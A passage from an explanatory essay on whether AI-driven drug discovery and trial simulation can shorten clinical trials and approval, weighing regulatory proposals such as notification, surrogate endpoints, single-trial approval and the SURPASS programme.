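That argument is persuasive for treating people who are already ill. It does not apply to prevention, where the volunteers are healthy, or to harms that appear late. A drug can also improve a measurement without improving patients' health. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers blood levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol, but the company reported in September 2026 that the drug had not reduced the risk of major heart attacks or strokes.

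The pelacarsen result also surprised BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that simulates trials. It uses DNA sequencing to model patients who match a trial's entry criteria, then models how they would respond to the drug. In July 2026 it gave the news agency Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results were known. Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, reported for Reuters in October that five of the first six had been correct:

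| Treatment | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Yes |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure of its first trial | Yes |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | No |

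Co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said the company "got the mechanism wrong" on pelacarsen because its model left out inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. Only a trial in real patients exposed the mistake, as Teslo would expect.

BioinvestGPT deserves some credit for making its predictions in advance. But coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, and the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 36% and almost 100%. Predicting disappointment every time would have scored four out of six, counting Wainua's weak benefit as a disappointment. The company has also made predictions for many other trials, all of which a fair score would include.

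On 3 December 2026, Biogen announced that its drug litifilimab had missed the main goals of two Phase 3 trials in the most common type of lupus. BioinvestGPT had predicted that both trials would fail. The trials enrolled more than 1,100 people in total, according to *Biogen's closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials* (Bell, 2026). Litifilimab succeeded in a separate trial against a form of lupus that affects the skin.

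Failure was a fairly safe prediction. Diana Gallagher, who leads clinical development in immunology at Biogen, had told Beasley that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so a model that learns from past trials might tend to predict failure. The simulation may also have predicted it for the wrong reason. It had rated the drug as poorly suited to these patients, whereas Biogen pointed out that patients on placebo had improved more than those on placebo in its Phase 2 trial.

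Regulators would need a much longer record before they let a simulator replace a trial. To be 95% confident that a simulator is wrong less than 5% of the time, they would need about 60 correct predictions in a row. Developers could test the simulator on old trials, but it might already have learned the outcomes from its training data. Predicting the outcomes of new trials avoids that problem, but the results can take years.

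Simulations are more useful at present for deciding which drugs to test, since some simulations take a month or less. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the simulation company QuantHealth, says human trials will always be necessary, but he wants companies to run fewer trials that are going to fail. That would free patients and staff for trials of other drugs, but a trial of a drug that works would take as long as before.

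## Proposals to speed up trials and approval, and the objections

Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will take roughly three years, but only one of those years is needed to see the drug's effect on patients. Much of the rest is spent opening hospital sites, signing contracts and finding patients, which better rules and institutions could speed up. Shortening the year of observation would require regulators to judge the drug on an earlier measurement.

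### Notification instead of permission

In the United States, a company needs the approval of both an ethics board and the FDA before it gives a new drug to a person for the first time. Most early trials in Australia need no such permission from the regulator. PSANZ's *Conducting a clinical trial or research study in Australia*, a guide from a society of specialists in newborn and maternal care, sets out the main steps:

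1. An ethics committee approves the trial, including the information sheet and consent form for volunteers.
2. The hospital authorises the trial on its premises after checking matters such as the contract and who pays if a volunteer is harmed.
3. The company notifies the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national regulator.

The TGA does not evaluate data about the trial when it is notified, but it can inspect the trial later or stop it. Under a separate scheme, trials of some products need the TGA's approval before they start. According to *Navigating Australia's clinical trial landscape*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons, a trial is more likely to need that approval if the product is novel, complex or uncertain.

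Teslo wants the United States to adopt notification for most first trials of small-molecule drugs, the chemically made compounds found in most pills. The FDA would keep its power to halt trials and would still examine riskier products, such as new gene therapies. She argues that the FDA and the ethics boards now duplicate each other's work, though she accepts that the boards would need more scientific expertise to do it alone.

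The evidence on how much time this would save is thin. Teslo's estimate that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast rests on informal interviews with industry leaders. In a September press release, the FDA (2026) said first trials in humans can take up to two years in the United States and are "much faster" in China and Australia, but it gave no figures for those countries.

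The FDA's review takes only 30 days, so most of the time saved would have to come from preparing the application faster. In *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing*, Nguyen puts the average time between a company's preliminary meeting with the FDA and its final application at more than a year. Some companies prepare more manufacturing data than Phase 1 requires, and the FDA estimates that they could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what is required. If so, clearer instructions might achieve much of what Teslo wants from notification.

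Saving one year is a modest gain in a ten-year process, but a team that needs three early trials in sequence could save three years. Teslo supports the reform mainly for this reason, since early trials supply the human data that AI models lack.

Critics of an earlier essay by Teslo and Jack Scannell said that easier trials risk treating biotechnology "like a casino", as Teslo recounts in another essay for Asimov Press. They fear that companies would test more drugs that turn out to be harmful instead of designing better ones. More trials would expose more volunteers to risk, but a regulator's permission does not guarantee safety. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after their first dose of an antibody called TGN1412, in a trial that the British regulator had authorised.

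The FDA has chosen a more cautious reform. Its new pilot programme pairs companies with research institutions that help them prepare their applications, and FDA staff review each part as it is finished, but the 30-day review remains. Companies had until 30 October 2026 to apply. *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that many people were interested. The pilot has no results yet. To judge it, the FDA will need to compare participants with similar companies outside the pilot, because the companies it selects may be better prepared than most.

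### Contracts, sites and recruitment

Many of the delays are outside the FDA's control. Anthony Letai, director of the National Cancer Institute, complained in November 2026 that starting a cancer trial takes 150 days (The Cancer Letter, *NCI’s Letai, FDA’s Diamantas identify strategies to speed up cancer trials*, 2026). He wants drug companies and cancer centres to agree on contracts faster, and the centres to accept a little more risk. AI can draft a contract in minutes, but the hospital still has to decide which risks to accept.

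Federal law may also discourage patients from taking part in trials, because companies that cover patients' costs must avoid breaking anti-kickback rules. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, reports that the health department's inspector general has asked whether those rules need more exemptions.

AI improved recruitment in a randomised comparison published in 2025 by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Staff screened the records of about 4,500 patients for a heart failure trial, and enrolled 35 patients with help from a language model and 19 when working by hand. If every trial recruited that much faster, the 16 months IQVIA reports for enrolment would fall to about nine.

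That would be a substantial saving for trials of common diseases. Where companies compete for the same few patients, faster searching would mostly move patients from one trial to another. New sites could help by reaching patients who live far from existing ones. *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) describes a government project that will use AI to prepare hospitals that have never run a trial. Teslo expects AI to help only "at the margins" without deep regulatory reform. The Boston result suggests AI could save several months per trial, which is useful but far too little to cut ten years to one.

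### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement that regulators accept as a predictor of the outcome that matters. In osteoporosis trials, bone density could replace fractures as the measured outcome. Suppose a drug raises hip bone density by 3% compared with a placebo, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 4%. A trial with about 56 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas trials that count fractures need 10,000 or more. Companies would still have to test the drug in many more than 56 people to rule out rare harms.

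Teslo's case study describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint. She attributes the delay to companies keeping their trial data separate and to a long, opaque regulatory process, rather than to the science. Nobody had much incentive to pay for the work, because any company can use a surrogate once it has been validated. Solving these problems could bring large benefits if the cancer study she cites is right that shorter trials attract more investment.

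There were also scientific reasons for caution. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about 35% over four years but did not make bones stronger. The women taking it had about as many spinal fractures as those on placebo, and three times as many fractures elsewhere.

Other surrogates have failed in similar ways. A reader on the Asimov Press website points out that drugs that raise HDL, or "good" cholesterol, repeatedly failed to prevent heart disease. One of them, torcetrapib, raised HDL by 72% in a trial of 15,000 people, but more people died on it than on the comparison treatment. A surrogate is most trustworthy for drugs that work like the ones used to validate it. If an AI found drugs that work through entirely new mechanisms, the old surrogates would be less reliable for many of them.

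The United States already has a compromise called accelerated approval. Since 1992 the FDA has approved drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, as long as the company later confirms the benefit. Schiller told the Senate that the FDA had approved more than 300 drugs this way and, by the end of 2021, had converted half of the approvals to ordinary ones. The median conversion took 3.2 years, so patients got those drugs about three years sooner.

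The other half includes drugs whose trials were still running as well as drugs that failed. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023. A fair assessment of the policy must weigh those 12 years against the years saved in approving drugs that work. Congress tightened the rules in 2022 by requiring the FDA to set conditions for the confirming study before it grants accelerated approval. This makes surrogates safer to use only if companies finish the studies and the FDA acts on the results.

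### Fewer trials and fewer gaps

For decades the FDA usually expected two rigorous trials before it approved a drug. In February 2026 its leaders said that one would become the "default position", according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). The agency's revised draft guidance is more qualified, describing circumstances in which one rigorous trial may be enough if other evidence supports the result.

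Whether one trial is enough depends heavily on how many of the drugs being tested work. Suppose each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a useful drug and a 2.5% chance of making a useless one look beneficial. Of 100 drugs tested, the FDA would then approve:

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Useful drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One | 40 | 1.3 |
| 50 | Two | 32 | 0.03 |
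| 10 | One | 8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | Two | 6.4 | 0.06 |

If half the drugs tested work, requiring a second trial blocks about eight useful drugs for every useless one. If only a tenth work, useless drugs make up more than a fifth of approvals based on a single trial. About 55% of drugs now pass Phase 3, so the first case is probably closer to the truth, and requiring only one trial looks reasonable for drugs with good earlier evidence. Companies often run the two trials in parallel, so dropping one would free up patients and money but might save little time.

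A more ambitious programme, SURPASS, aims to reduce the gaps between trials. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, launched it on 30 September 2026 through its research agency, ARPA-H. SURPASS will pay teams to try "phaseless" trials, in which testing continues without a stop between phases, and to analyse data as they arrive. Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*, reports that HHS is considering ending the traditional phases altogether.

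The programme's manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Owens that the five-year experiment could aim to cut development time by at least half and costs by a factor of ten. Halving the time is conceivable for some drugs, because so much of it now passes between trials. But companies also use those gaps to raise money and decide whether to test a drug in a larger trial. Removing the gaps could put more patients in trials of drugs that companies would otherwise have dropped, unless the teams set strict rules in advance for ending a trial early.

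### Evidence from AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei expects AI to send many more drugs into testing, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. He expects these drugs to have larger effects and fewer side effects. He says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that drugs often fail and often cause harm. Without reform, he writes, AI will "jam or overload this system".

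He wants regulators to decide now what it would take for them to accept six AI methods, so that companies can use them as soon as they work:

| Method | What it could replace or shorten |
|---|---|
| Modelling how the body handles a drug and responds to it | Some early experiments |
| Predicting toxicity | Tests in several animal species |
| Choosing doses more accurately | Trials of a wide range of doses |
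| Validating biomarkers with large datasets | Separate studies of each biomarker |
| Synthetic control arms, built from existing data | Recruiting as many people for a comparison group |
| Developing surrogate endpoints | Long waits, especially in ageing and brain diseases |

The first three would mostly speed up work before the largest trials. Surrogates could save the most time, but they carry the risks already described. Synthetic control arms would reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but people in old records may differ from trial volunteers in ways that nobody measured. Schiller also favours wider use of outside data for comparison, but calls the method challenging. It is safest when a drug's effect is too large for unmeasured differences between patients to explain, so it is better suited to the drugs Amodei expects than to most current ones.

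The FDA has begun writing guidance and rules for several of these methods. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company must state the question it will use the model to answer and show that the model is credible for that purpose. The FDA expects stronger proof when a decision relies heavily on the model and a mistake would be serious. In 2026 it added draft guidance on using computer models to choose the first human dose of some complex drugs. A rule it issued in September replaces references to animal testing with broader terms that cover other scientifically valid methods, but leaves the standard of evidence unchanged.

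The FDA is also trying to use trial data sooner. In April 2026 it announced steps towards trials that report results to it in real time (HHS, *FDA Announces Major Steps to Implement Real-Time Clinical Trials*). Its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, asked whether the agency could decide "based on less information" (RAPS, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*). Companies and academics responded by asking for clearer goals and specific measures of success (RAPS, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*). *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

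Amodei goes further than the FDA in asking for "radical and flexible" forms of accelerated approval and less scepticism towards drugs that work very well. He would be right if AI raised the share of drugs that work, because regulators could then safely ask for less proof from each, as the table of one and two trials shows. So far AI-discovered drugs have passed Phase 2 at about the usual rate, so regulators have little reason to relax their standards for them as a group. They could do so for an individual drug whose early trials show a very large effect.

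His company, Anthropic, also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI to drug developers and would benefit if regulators accepted evidence from AI models. The company recently presented a model that it said could help researchers design drugs ten times faster, then temporarily withdrew the model during a dispute with the federal government, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. That interest is a good reason to have people outside the AI companies test such models.

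### Matching the proof to the doubt

That August 2026 article is by Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs and advises regulators. They propose that the FDA state which uncertainty each of its requirements is meant to resolve. Under their proposal, the FDA would accept a validated model, laboratory data or a small study if that evidence can resolve the uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if only a randomised trial can.

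Epstein and Niazi argue that some trials of biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological drugs, may be unnecessary. Laboratory instruments can compare a copy with the original so closely that another trial of its effectiveness may add little. A drug for Alzheimer's disease that acts on an untested target does need a trial, because no model can show that it will help patients. They would also require developers to check their models against real patients' outcomes, disclose the models' training data and weaknesses to reviewers, and keep monitoring drugs after approval.

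The principle is sensible, and Teslo and Amodei could probably both accept it. But it is difficult to judge how much uncertainty remains. Pelacarsen failed even though many researchers had good genetic reasons to expect it to work. Companies will usually see less remaining uncertainty than the regulator does, and settling each dispute separately would take up reviewers' time. The approach will work best where the FDA can write rules for a whole class of products, as it has begun to do for biosimilars.

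### Weak drugs, high prices and poor countries

Some critics doubt that more drugs would help patients much. Most cancer drugs approved in the United States do not offer a substantial benefit on the European Society for Medical Oncology's scale. Cheaper trials and lower standards could produce more such drugs. Faster trials with the same standards would be less likely to do so, since they would also identify weak drugs sooner.

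Even a very good drug may cost too much. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Paradox of Personalized Medicine* cites an economic model in which a company can expect no return on a drug for a mutation that fewer than 0.6% of patients have, however well the drug works. At 0.05%, the company would have to charge more than $20 million per patient per year to break even. Reform would help, because testing accounts for much of the cost. But even if SURPASS cut all the costs behind that price tenfold, the drug would still need to cost about $2 million per patient per year.

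Amodei is fairly confident about access in rich countries. He told Patel that regulators find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and can make a lot of money. He worries that approval will be too slow, but not that it will block the benefits. His view is plausible for a drug that patients can see working. Osteoporosis drugs are a counterexample, since the cost of trials has kept most investors away.

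He worries more about poor countries, where markets work badly and many people still lack older technologies. To a lesser degree, he also worries about poor areas of rich countries, such as rural Mississippi. The history of HIV treatment supports his concern about poor countries. Drug combinations made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries from 1996, but they cost more than $10,000 a year. Few Africans received them until generic manufacturers offered them for about $350 a year in 2001 and foreign donors began to pay for them on a large scale.

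Amodei says Anthropic is working with philanthropists and groups that deliver medicine in Africa, India and Latin America. He hopes some of the new AI-driven drug companies will start in developing countries. These companies might work on diseases neglected in richer markets, but they would still need governments or donors to buy the drugs for patients who cannot pay.
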